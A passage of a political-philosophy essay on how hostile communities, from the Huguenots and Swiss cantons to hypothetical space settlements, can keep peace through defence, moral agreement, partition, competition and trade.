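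The terms of the settlement affect whether this happens. Rawls wants a constitution to fix basic rights permanently, because people stay hostile if they might lose their rights whenever the balance of power shifts. On this view, it would be a mistake for the river towns to meet every ten years and renegotiate the freedom to leave according to their latest populations, because each town would spend the decade preparing for the next negotiation.

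Richard Dees, in *Trust and Toleration*, is less optimistic than Rawls, who thinks cooperation comes first and changes people's values later. Dees studied the religious wars in France and England, and argues that toleration needs trust between groups that have excellent reasons to distrust each other. He thinks they overcome this distrust only through a fundamental shift in values, which he calls a conversion, and that they must do so before they can trust each other enough to build the institutions that toleration needs.

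Walls could help start the process Rawls describes, since they let the towns stop fighting before they trust each other much, but they do not supply the cooperation that comes next. Rawls was writing about citizens who live under the same institutions all their lives, whereas two towns that each make their own food, power and medicine could live in peace for a hundred years without learning anything good about each other. The trade, the shared river and the panel of judges would do more to build trust than the walls, because they give people on both sides something to do together.

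### Defenders of the modus vivendi

Several political theorists think Rawls asked for too much agreement. The best known, John Gray, argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that important human goods often conflict and that no single ranking of them is correct. He concludes that people can't be expected to converge on one set of liberal principles and should look for terms on which different ways of life can coexist.

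In *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, Ferrara replies that Gray misreads Rawls, who meant the overlapping consensus as an ideal that societies can work towards, or a standard for judging them, not as a description of existing ones. This reply defends the ideal but leaves open what the river towns should do while they lack such a consensus.

Gray's approach also has a drawback for liberals. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (2018) argues that it handles diversity better than the usual defences of liberalism but takes away liberalism's claim to be better founded than other regimes. If peace is the reason to accept the free town's laws, it is an equally good reason to accept the strict town's. Supporters of peaceful pluralism may welcome this, but people who hope to free the strict town's daughters will not.

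David McCabe is closer to liberalism than some of these critics. In *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), he defends liberal institutions as a compromise that people can accept even if they would have preferred a state built on their own beliefs. According to the political theorist Gentile, McCabe objects that Rawls's theory relies on a substantive consensus. The strict town would have to accept the theory's moral principles before it got peace.

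John Horton goes further and separates the idea from liberalism altogether. In *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi* (2018), he describes a modus vivendi as an arrangement that nobody considers ideal but that all the parties are prepared to live with. It can last a long time and become part of a country's institutions. People may accept it out of self-interest, caution, moral belief or a mixture of these, so Horton rejects Rawls's assumption that a modus vivendi rests on interests alone. In an earlier essay, *Realism, liberal moralism and a political theory of modus vivendi* (2010), he requires only that the settlement preserve peace and security and that the parties generally find it acceptable.

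Horton excludes arrangements that people obey only because of a serious and direct threat. He calls these tyranny or oppression, even if nobody is fighting. He admits that the line is hard to draw, but his condition seems to favour defences over weapons. A town is plainly under threat if it refrains from attacking because its neighbour has promised to burn its harvest, but not if it refrains because it could not break through its neighbour's wall.

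Other defenders appeal to the value of peace itself. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu 2021) describes Fabian Wendt as treating peace as a value distinct from Rawls's justice but compatible with liberal aims. A believer who thinks the border is unjust can then have a moral reason to respect it, because she thinks a war would be worse. This requires much less moral agreement than Rawls wanted, but it still requires some agreement about the value of peace, which a crusader who thinks souls matter more does not share.

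Basu notes that even Horton and Wendt accept Rawls's low opinion of agreements based purely on self-interest, but she challenges it. She draws on mathematical models of democracy in which parties obey the rules only because it is in their interest. In these models, selfish citizens can restrain themselves, compromise, and keep the system going even when the distribution of power changes.

An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose holding office is worth 10 to a party, and opposition is worth 4 because the losers keep their basic rights. A party with a chance p of winning elections can expect 4 + 6p if it obeys the rules. Suppose it has the same chance p of winning a civil war, defeat leaves it with nothing, and fighting subtracts 1 from either outcome. It can then expect 10p − 1 from starting a war. Obeying is better at every value of p, because a party that becomes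 strong enough to win a war also becomes popular enough to win elections.

The party's advantage from obeying shrinks from 5 to 1 as p rises from 0 to 1, so the danger is greatest when one side is dominant. The example also leaves out the possibility that a party wins office and then cancels the next election. But the river towns have a larger problem, because they hold no elections together. If the strict town doubles in size, it gains nothing extra under the settlement, and war may become its only way to turn its new strength into influence. A shared council could give a growing town more say over trade and the river, as long as neither town could vote on how the other worships.

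Moral agreement has weaknesses of its own. Rawls says his consensus survives changes in power as long as people continue to hold the views that support it. That is a demanding condition, since a religious revival can change what a town believes within a generation. He also compares the habits of tolerance and fairness to capital, which loses value unless people keep renewing it. People who share a religion or a constitution also still fight. Catholic France fought Catholic Spain for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and in 1631 Cardinal Richelieu, the French king's chief minister, agreed to pay Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs.

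Security and moral agreement can therefore back each other up. Suppose that in each generation the towns' defences and their moral agreement each have a 20% chance of failing. A peace that depended on only one of them would have about a 33% chance of lasting five generations. If either were enough to keep the peace, the failures were unrelated, and people repaired whatever failed before the next generation, the chance would be about 82%. In practice the failures may well be related, because a wave of religious anger can both destroy goodwill and lead people to spend more on weapons.

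### France's fortified Protestants

Rawls used the wars of religion to explain what liberalism was for, an approach that *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism* calls "virtually a cliché". Those wars are also an unusually direct test of whether fortifications can protect a minority that the majority believes is damned.

In April 1598 King Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which ended 36 years of religious war. Henry had converted from Protestantism to Catholicism to secure his throne. About a million of France's nearly twenty million people were Protestants, known as Huguenots. The edict let them worship in specified places, hold public office, and bring cases before special courts with judges of both religions.

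The edict came with two royal warrants, one of which let the Huguenots keep the towns they held, with their own garrisons, for eight years. Historians count about 150 to 200 places, depending on how they treat the smaller ones. About fifty were major strongholds, known as places of safety. The king promised 180,000 écus a year for the garrisons. The crown later extended the arrangement several times.

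This defence was strange because the crown paid for it, and the Huguenots mainly needed protection from the crown. The promise about the towns was also weaker than the rest of the settlement. The edict went to France's high courts for registration as law, but the warrants were personal promises by the king, with an end date. The arrangement suited Henry, who trusted his former allies and needed them quiet, but it gave the Huguenots much less protection from a king who had different aims.

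His son Louis XIII took an army into the largely Protestant territory of Béarn in 1620 and restored Catholic worship there. A Huguenot assembly met at the port of La Rochelle against the king's orders and organised the Protestant regions for war. The Huguenots saw this as self-defence, while the king saw it as proof that part of his kingdom had its own army and might invite in a foreign one. Both sides had good reason to be afraid, and the fortified towns added to the fears of both, since they protected the Huguenots but also made a rebellion possible.

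Louis captured many of the towns in 1621 and 1622, though Montauban withstood a siege. The peace of 1622 left the Huguenots with La Rochelle and Montauban as their main strongholds. Five years later, royal troops surrounded La Rochelle. Many Protestants elsewhere in France stayed out of the war, but an English fleet came to help the city. Richelieu's engineers closed the harbour with a sea wall about 1.5 kilometres long, and English attempts to bring in food failed.

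The city surrendered in October 1628, after about fourteen months. By common estimates, only about 5,000 of its roughly 27,000 people were still alive in the city, and most of the dead had starved or died of disease. The king's army never had to storm the walls. Even fortifications that make an assault hopeless can fail to protect a city if the attacker controls everything around it and is willing to wait. Every Huguenot town had this weakness because its enemy ruled the surrounding kingdom.

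The Peace of Alès in June 1629 took away the Huguenots' remaining fortifications and their right to hold political assemblies, but left them free to worship. Rawls's theory and a theory based purely on power make different predictions about what would happen next. The second predicts that the crown would suppress the Huguenots' religion fairly soon, because they could no longer defend themselves, but the crown waited 56 years. Toleration lasted longer without fortified towns than the 31 years it had lasted with them, and there was much less fighting between the crown and the Huguenots.

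Part of the reason may be that the Huguenots were no longer frightening. They stayed loyal during the Fronde, the revolts against the crown between 1648 and 1653, and the young Louis XIV publicly thanked them for it. This looks like the beginning of the trust that Rawls describes, but it did not last. From the 1660s Louis's officials read the edict as narrowly as they could and closed hundreds of Protestant churches. From 1681 they lodged soldiers in Protestant homes and let the soldiers mistreat the families until they converted.

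In October 1685 Louis revoked the edict, saying that most Protestants had already become Catholics and no longer needed it. He ordered the pastors to leave France and forbade other Protestants to go. About 200,000 people escaped anyway, although men caught at the border could spend the rest of their lives rowing in the king's galleys.

Rawls's prediction about the sixteenth century came true in the seventeenth, when the king stopped tolerating the Huguenots once he no longer had to fear them. Rawls's account of how trust grows may also explain why it failed to grow here. The Huguenots kept showing the king that they would do their part, but he had little need to do the same for them, so he had no reason to change his beliefs.

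It is harder to say what would have happened if the Huguenots had kept their towns. Soldiers could not have moved into the houses of a city that controlled its own gates, so the persecution of the 1680s would have required sieges. The towns had protected the Huguenots for a generation, but they were also the main reason the crown went to war in the 1620s, when its aims were still fairly limited. That war ended the Huguenots' military power. By then, there had been very little progress toward the moral agreement that might have replaced the towns as protection.

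### Mountains and institutions in Switzerland

Buterin uses Switzerland as an example of mountains protecting freedom, but its religious history is more violent than this suggests. Swiss Catholics and Protestants fought five civil wars over religion in just over three centuries. Both faiths survived all five, which the French failed to achieve.

At the time of the Reformation, Switzerland was an alliance of thirteen small states, called cantons, with no central government. Zurich and Bern became Protestant, while Uri, Schwyz, Unterwalden, Lucerne and Zug, in and around the central mountains, stayed Catholic.

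| War | What set it off | Who won | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1529 | Schwyz burned a Protestant preacher | Neither side, as they settled without a battle | The Catholic cantons gave up an alliance with Austria |
| 1531 | Protestant cantons cut off food supplies to the Catholic ones | The Catholic cantons | Each canton kept its own religion, and Catholics gained the advantage in jointly ruled lands |
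| 1656 | Protestants fled from Schwyz to Zurich | The Catholic cantons | The earlier terms largely remained |
| 1712 | Protestants and Catholics in the Toggenburg valley resisted the abbot who ruled them | The Protestant cantons | The two religions became equal in the jointly ruled lands |
| 1847 | Seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance | The federal majority | A federal state with its own government |

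Rawls's objection fits much of this table. The settlement of 1531 favoured the Catholics because they had won. By 1712 Zurich and Bern had become much stronger, and they used a war to change the terms. But the change was limited, and the settlement survived. The Protestants demanded equality in the lands that both sides ruled and took some territory, but they left the Catholic cantons their religion.

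The war of 1656 shows how a dispute about leaving can threaten peace between neighbours. A group of secret Protestants escaped from the village of Arth, in Schwyz, to Zurich. Schwyz wanted them back, seized their property, and executed some of those who had stayed. Zurich demanded that the refugees get their property back. The cantons had agreed that each could choose its own religion, but they had not agreed on what property people who rejected that religion could take with them when they left.

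Terrain probably helped the Catholic cantons survive beside larger neighbours. Occupying the high valleys of Uri would have been difficult and unrewarding for Zurich. But the mountains also left these cantons reliant on grain from the lowlands, so Zurich and Bern tried to starve them into concessions in 1531. In response, the Catholic cantons marched out and won a battle at Kappel, on fairly gentle ground near Zurich. The Protestant reformer Huldrych Zwingli died there with about 500 of Zurich's men.

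A comparison with nearby Graubünden suggests that terrain alone was not enough to keep the peace. Graubünden was an equally mountainous alliance of communities, also divided between Catholics and Protestants. In 1620 Catholics in the Valtellina, a valley it ruled, killed several hundred Protestants. For almost twenty years afterwards, Spanish, Austrian and French armies fought over the region because its passes connected Spain's territory in Italy with Austria. The Alps also did not stop France from conquering Switzerland in 1798.

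Swiss institutions gave the cantons reasons to keep dealing with one another. Their delegates met regularly in an assembly called the Diet. Catholic and Protestant cantons jointly ruled several territories and shared the income, so both sides would have lost money and influence in a permanent break. Other cantons often offered to mediate. In 1597, with their help, the canton of Appenzell divided peacefully into a Catholic half and a Protestant half, and the two halves shared its vote in the Diet.

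We can't measure exactly how much of the difference these institutions explain. The cantons were also more evenly matched than the French king and the Huguenots, and they had common enemies. But the mountains stayed the same from 1529 to 1847, so they cannot explain why the cantons sometimes fought and sometimes went more than a century without a religious war, or why the religious wars stopped in 1847.

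The last war began after Lucerne invited the Jesuits, a Catholic order that Protestants hated, to teach there in 1844. Armed bands of radicals attacked the canton, and seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund. The majority in the Diet saw the league as a threat to the country and ordered it to dissolve. When the league refused, a federal army of about 100,000 men defeated it in less than a month, and about a hundred people died. Most of the fighting was in the lowlands around Fribourg and Lucerne, and the mountain cantons surrendered after Lucerne fell.

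The constitution of 1848 then created a common ruler with limited powers, which defence was supposed to make unnecessary. It took foreign policy and the power to make war away from the cantons but left them in control of their schools and most of their laws. Each canton received two seats in the upper house and each half-canton one, so the small Catholic cantons kept more influence than their populations would have given them. Most of the defeated cantons voted against the constitution but had to accept it.

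Moral agreement came slowly, after the peace. The constitution banned the Jesuits, and in the 1870s the government and the Catholic Church had another bitter dispute, though this one did not lead to war. The first politician from the Catholic conservative opposition joined the federal government in 1891. Swiss voters removed the ban on the Jesuits only in 1973, 126 years after the war.

Security gave the Swiss time to reach agreement, because neither religious group could destroy the other while they were learning to share a country. This is close to what Rawls expected, except that the decisive step was a military victory, after which the majority imposed a common government and treated the losers well enough to win them over. The outcome might have been much worse if the war had lasted five years instead of a month, or if the victors had persecuted the losers as Louis XIV persecuted French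 Protestants.

### Separating hostile groups

France and Switzerland are only two cases. Modern civil wars offer a larger sample for the related question of whether hostile groups can live in peace once each has its own defensible territory. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) that they can, and that after enough killing, little else would work.

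Kaufmann's reasoning builds on the security dilemma. Suppose two hundred families from each river town live on the other bank. Once a war has started, neither town's wall protects these families, and the only way to make them safe is to capture the land around them. Each town therefore has a reason to attack first, even if it only wants to save its own people. If the families moved home, both towns could stay behind their walls. In his view, whether the groups live apart in places they can defend matters much more than whether each has its own state.

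He counted 27 ethnic civil wars that ended between 1944 and 1994. Twelve ended when one side won outright, five when the country was divided, and two when outside armies suppressed the fighting. Only eight ended with an agreement that kept the country together. Negotiated reunions were uncommon, but we can't tell from these counts whether separation made peace last longer.

In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000), Nicholas Sambanis tested whether partition makes civil war less likely to return. He studied 125 civil wars since 1945 and compared the 21 that had led to partition with the rest, allowing for differences such as how long and deadly the wars had been. Partition did not significantly reduce the risk of another war.

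Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder reached the opposite conclusion in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007). They studied 72 civil wars from 1945 to 2002 in which groups fought over which nation should have a state. Partition into separate, internationally recognised states produced a more lasting peace than keeping a unitary state, giving a region autonomy, or leaving it separate in practice but unrecognised. They think this is because groups that share a state have to keep bargaining over who controls it.

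Both results may be correct, because Sambanis included many kinds of civil war, while Chapman and Roeder looked only at disputes over nationhood and counted a division as partition only if other countries recognised it. Their theory also differs from Kaufmann's. Kaufmann thinks that people are safer when they live apart, while Chapman and Roeder think that peace depends on which institutions have authority over whom.

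In *Partitioning to Peace* (2008), Carter Johnson examined how completely each partition separated the groups. When the separation was complete, neither war nor smaller-scale violence returned for at least five years, while incomplete partitions did worse. This supports Kaufmann, though five years is a short test for a claim about lasting peace. Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl used revised data in *What's in a Line?* (2009) and again concluded that partition does not generally prevent a return to war.

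Small samples make the disagreement hard to resolve. Suppose war returns after 40% of conflicts without partition. If partition made no difference, we would expect war to return after about eight of 20 partitions. Chance alone would produce five or fewer returns about one time in eight, so a count of five would not clearly show that partition works.

The wars that end in partition may also differ from the rest. Suppose that war returns after 50% of bitter conflicts and 20% of milder ones, and that partition cuts each figure by a fifth, to 40% and 16%. If 80% of partitions follow bitter conflicts, but only 30% of other settlements do, war will return after about 35% of partitions and 29% of other settlements. Partition would look harmful even though it helped in both kinds of conflict. Researchers try to correct for this, but they cannot measure bitterness well.

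These studies mostly measure what happens after a war ends, so none of them captures the full harm of separating people. The partition of India in 1947 drove more than twelve million people from their homes, and estimates of the dead range from a few hundred thousand to two million. India and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir within months. Under Kaufmann's solution, the families who move often have no choice, so a policy meant to let communities live by their own values can begin by destroying mixed communities.

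Cyprus is the closest thing to a long experiment in security without agreement. Greek and Turkish Cypriots lived in mixed towns and villages across the island until violence began to separate them in the 1960s. In 1974 Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. Very few people have been killed in the conflict since. United Nations soldiers patrol a strip of land between the two sides, and Turkey keeps tens of thousands of troops in the north.

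Greek and Turkish Cypriots have lived apart without agreement for half a century, but a foreign army guarantees their separation, and most Greek Cypriots regard that army as an occupier. The two sides have not settled their dispute in that time. When the crossing points opened in 2003, people crossed millions of times with few violent incidents, which suggests that ordinary Cypriots had less to fear from one another than their history implied. The following year, about two-thirds of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted a United Nations plan to reunite the island, but about three-quarters of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it.

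## Competition without conquest, and the settlement of space

Suppose the river towns do better than Cyprus and stay at peace for 500 years with no foreign army between them. The strict town keeps its law and its border. Its neighbours work on holy days, have more children and save more money, and by the end they own almost everything outside the two towns. Nobody attacked the strict town, but it has hardly any say in what the world has become.

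In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general danger an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. An area of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called this humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he conceded that no early farmers left memoirs regretting the change. He considers the account plausible but not proven.

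A future still counts as chosen if it is a compromise that gives nobody their first preference, or if people deliberately set up competition within it, as they do with elections. The test is whether people would have chosen it beforehand. Their descendants' contentment with it isn't enough, because competition could have produced that contentment by favouring people who like the new way of life.

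That is easiest to imagine with minds that run on computers. If employers copy the digital workers who most enjoy working, those workers will soon outnumber the rest, although nobody decided that minds should care mainly about work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness altogether because it doesn't help them compete.

Competition seems weaker than this today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even where this puts them at an economic disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why the freedom to make such choices might not last. Incomes are far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, which may not continue once technology approaches its physical limits. Technology also changes too quickly now for the most competitive institutions to displace the others before conditions change again.

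### What could stop competition from deciding

A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage, such as copying minds without limit, but it might use this power badly or not at all.

Strong coordination between separate communities could do the same job. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, found a way to prevent overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for where each boat would start, and moved along one place a day. They also monitored compliance themselves.

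Communities that distrust each other might want machines to enforce a larger agreement. Assadi uses a 2015 programming contest to show why such machines are hard to trust. Entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads, and the code had to look honest to expert readers while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

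A strong defensive advantage would require no agreement. Assadi uses the term to mean that a community is safe from attack and can also ignore its competitors without giving up its chance to determine what happens later.

He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these safeguards. If that is right, the probability of such a future is at least

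P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Suppose each safeguard has a 40% chance of appearing if the earlier ones do not. The chance that none appears is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Bringing it below 1% would require a chance of nearly 80% for each safeguard. Assadi offers no estimates. The formula assumes that humanity survives and that competition would certainly prevail without the safeguards, so the true chance of competition prevailing could be lower if something he has not considered could also hold it back.

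### The Andaman Islands

Assadi uses the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as an example of defence protecting an uncompetitive way of life. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the continents, but for a long time they lacked the ships to reach the most isolated islands. Some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering.

The sea had protected the islanders, but they could not improve this defence. Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the people who lived near it. The Sentinelese, on a smaller island, still live apart. They shoot arrows at visitors, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary, but arrows would not stop a modern state. Their isolation now depends on the restraint of India, a much stronger neighbour, which forbids people to approach the island.

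Assadi doesn't claim that future technology will favour defence. Even if it does, he adds, communities may have to give up consumption today for benefits in the distant future, and they may be unwilling to do so. They would also need to know far more than anyone does now about the long-run effects of their actions. Competition could also start again whenever civilisations from different planets met, a problem he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden.

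### Competing first and living by one's values later

To avoid being outgrown, a community might compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, then live as it wished. Assadi traces this idea to the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. The strict town could work on holy days for 500 years to match its neighbours' growth, then return to its law once nobody could threaten it.

Waiting suits people who care about how much good they can eventually do. It suits the strict town badly, because a law against work on holy days also applies during the wait. The town's aims may also change in that time. If each generation had a 5% chance of abandoning the plan for good, the plan would have only a 36% chance of surviving twenty generations. By then the town's leaders might be people who had risen because they were good at business, and who saw no reason to stop doing it.

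In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a more hopeful version of the same process. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, and may have more children, so their values could spread without persuasion or force. Many altruists care about the distant future, but fanatics might too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the important decisions may come too soon for such people to gain much influence.

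### Safe but outgrown

Suppose two communities start with equal wealth. One grows at 1% a year and the other at 2%, and neither ever attacks.

| Years | Slower community's wealth (start = 1) | Faster community's wealth (start = 1) | Slower community's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 27% |
| 200 | 7.3 | 52 | 12% |
| 300 | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| 500 | 145 | 20,000 | 0.7% |

After 500 years, the slower-growing community is 145 times richer than when it began, but it owns only 0.7% of the two communities' combined wealth.

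Whether this matters depends on what the slower community wants. If it wants good schools, full churches and its own valley, 145 times its original wealth is more than enough. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, people with ordinary ideas of a good life keep the Milky Way, while people who want to create as much happiness as possible take all the other galaxies we can reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want, even though the first has a tiny share of the galaxies.

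A small share is a disaster for people who think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, however many there are already. With 0.7% of the resources, they can achieve about 0.7% of what they hoped for. People in the strict town would have a similar problem if they cared about the souls of everyone alive, not only their own members.

It also matters wherever the communities share something. If both bid for an empty valley, the faster-growing community can easily outbid the slower-growing one. If a common council allocates votes by population, and population has grown in step with wealth, the slower community has 0.7% of the votes on decisions about the river and the atmosphere.

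A community's security may depend on keeping up with its rivals' growth. Suppose that each community spends the same fraction of its wealth on arms, and that an attacker must spend five times as much as the defender to break through. The faster-growing community could break through after about 163 years. If the slower-growing one spent ten times that fraction on defence, it would be safe for about 400 years, though this would probably slow its growth further. To stay safe for all 500 years without spending a larger fraction, it would need defences that an attacker had to outspend by 138 to one.

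If the slower community competed at 2% for 500 years, it would still own half of everything. But if it then returned to 1% while its rival continued at 2%, its share would fall to 0.7% over the next 500 years. Competing first and slowing down later would preserve its influence only if the competition had ended by then. That might happen if wealth came to depend on some fixed resource, such as land or stars, and somebody already owned all of it. Until then, whoever expands fastest can gain a lasting advantage.

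### The race for unclaimed resources

Space contains almost all the resources that nobody yet owns. According to MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a country or company that took the solar system's resources first could gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow and dominate everyone else without military action.

Beyond the solar system, the race may favour people who care about little except expansion. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi explains that nobody can travel faster than light, so whoever leaves first gets a lead that is hard to close. Suppose two groups travel along the same line of stars and each trip takes 100 years. One group spends ten years at each star building ships for the next trip. The other spends fifteen, because it also builds concert halls. They reach the first star together, but the group that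 builds only ships reaches every later star before its rival and is 500 years ahead after 100 stars.

MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale settlement to keep more options open. This would require a kind of coordination that is rare, because a single defector could gain enormously by settling first. Delay might also sacrifice economic growth. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), point out that an economy growing at 3% a year grows roughly 360-fold in 200 years. They doubt that a society could spend two centuries reflecting on its values before settling space unless it blocked much of that growth.

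### Attack and defence between the stars

Distance protects communities in space for the same reason Boulding gave for Earth, that strength declines with distance from home. An attacker ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to arrive. If the target grows at 2% a year, it will be about nine times as large when the fleet arrives as it looked at launch. The defenders could see the launch 90 years before the attack and could use all their star's energy against the fleet.

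The expansion of the universe may eventually provide a perfect defence. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will separate groups of galaxies until nothing can travel between them. This separation will not protect neighbours within the same group, and it will come far too late to affect the race for resources. It would also stop anyone from leaving an abusive civilisation for another group or sending help to its victims from outside.

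Conquering a distant planet looks hard, but destroying life on it may be easier. A one-kilogram object that hits a planet at a tenth of the speed of light releases about as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT. Faster objects also give less warning. From ten light years away, an object travelling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive only about thirteen months after the light from its launch. People scattered across many habitats would be harder to kill than people on a single planet, which can't move out of the way.

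The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would lead to endless conflict. Settlers would develop into many species with different bodies, religions and political systems, and the distances would be too great for a common ruler to keep order. Torres expected civilisations to live in constant fear of one another and thought some might build weapons that could destroy whole galaxies.

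The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He calculates that tearing apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about as much energy as is contained in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. It would also take tens of millions of years or more, so the victims would have plenty of time to prepare. He also objects that Torres treats all settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays in ancient empires. Only settlement across a whole galaxy or beyond would involve delays of thousands or millions of years.

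Ćirković's calculation is a good argument against one kind of weapon, but an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars. Jordan Stone, in a 2025 essay on interstellar travel, worries about disasters that spread by themselves, such as self-replicating machines or a collapse of the vacuum, which would change the laws of physics as it expanded. One reckless or unlucky settlement might destroy all the others. Stone concludes that to prevent this, a galactic civilisation would need extremely effective government before the first ships left.

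Stone's argument depends on the number of settlements. Ćirković cites a rule of thumb that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk we can't avoid. That natural risk is traditionally the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, roughly one in 100 million each year. If a million star systems each ran that risk of starting a disaster that spread everywhere, the chance of such a disaster would be 1% each year and 63% over a century. Defenses around each system would not help if nothing could stop the disaster once it began.

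Nobody knows whether such a disaster is physically possible, and Ćirković considers an unstable vacuum pure speculation. If every spreading disaster is impossible or easy to contain, having many settlements makes civilisation safer, because an asteroid or a supervolcano could destroy life on one planet but hardly on a million.

Ćirković also thinks Torres wrongly gives future beings the motives of evolved animals. He argues that aggression and loyalty to kin come from natural selection, and that minds that no longer reproduce biologically should lose them. But later in the same paper he compares a mind that only wants to make spaceships with one that only wants to make paperclips, and expects the spaceship-maker to win and fill the universe with its values. This is still selection, and it is very close to the future Assadi fears. Even if settlers lost their inherited taste for violence, those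 who cared most about building ships could still take over the galaxy.

### What a lasting defence would fix in place

If defence turns out to be strong in space, it will protect whatever is there when the borders settle. MacAskill discusses this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he adopts Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in. Under this definition, something is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Values are locked in if powerful actors are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside a narrow range.

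Rulers have always found it hard to make a society's values permanent, because they die, their children disagree with them, and outsiders interfere. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove each obstacle. A government could have an AI system enforce a constitution, keep copies of the original system in many places, and use them to check that later versions had not drifted. Leaders might live indefinitely or design their successors. Strong defences would keep outsiders from interfering, even if no single power ruled the world.

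Outsiders have changed societies for better and for worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention countries that gave up the slave trade under British pressure, Germany and Japan becoming democratic after the Second World War, and the long history of religious conversion by conquest. They also describe how the Mormon Church turned against polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the American government. If Utah had been impossible to invade or punish, the church might have kept the practice. Mill might have approved of that, but defences that strong could also protect a society that let nobody leave.

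Strong defence could also make an unfair first division of space permanent. Suppose one country develops starships ten years before its rivals and claims 90 of the nearest 100 star systems. If star systems are easy to defend, the others could not force it to share them, as they might one day do on Earth. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the final division would probably depend heavily on the first, though owners might sell or give away some systems.

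### Trade between value systems

Trade could make a bad division of space matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering in return, both think the world has improved. Communities could make similar bargains if they valued different places or resources, or if one wanted its benefits sooner than the other.

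Two communities with different values might also find a single use of resources that satisfies both. Suppose each owns 50 star systems, and one wants to fill its systems with happy beings and the other with wise ones. If a system filled with beings who were both happy and wise gave each community 80% of the value of a system used its own way, they would do better to fill all 100 systems with them. Each would then get the value of 80 systems used its own way instead of 50. If the compromise gave each only 40%, each would get the value of 40 systems, so they would do better to keep their systems separate.

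This can help even a community with a 0.7% share, as long as others give up little by granting what it wants. Most people might not care how anyone treats digital minds, but they might accept a modest payment to treat them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful about communities that each want as many resources as possible, don't mind when they get them, and have different uses for them. Two religions that want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have almost nothing to trade, because any star one gains is lost to the other.

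Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in engines and the other in computers, and they could exchange what they learn. Faster ships would let both reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Suppose each civilisation working alone would reach 50 galaxies and get 1 unit of value per galaxy. If sharing their research let each civilisation reach 60 galaxies and get 1.2 units per galaxy, each would have 72 units instead of 50, without agreeing about anything else.

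This is a good answer when the two religions are indifferent to each other's success, but it fails if each considers a temple to the other's god as bad as a temple to its own is good. Each would then gain 22 units from its own temples and lose 22 from its rival's, so neither would have a reason to share its engines.

### Threats that walls cannot stop

A community that cares about what happens elsewhere is also open to blackmail. In another example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. Bob's defences don't help, because the animals are on Alice's land. The strict town's neighbours could likewise demand money from it by threatening to pay their own children to blaspheme.

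If Bob gives in, Alice gains resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. He might announce that he will never give in, which would make threats pointless if everyone believed him, but Alice might carry out one threat to see whether he meant it.

A few such threats could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit used for threats does more harm than 99 units used well do good. The future as a whole is then worth nothing. The loss is smaller on moral views that give suffering less weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it worth giving up a good deal to prevent such threats, but they aren't sure that rival groups would agree on a legal system to do it, or that the system would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. Little public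 research exists, partly because writing about such threats might encourage them.

### Markets and democracy among the stars

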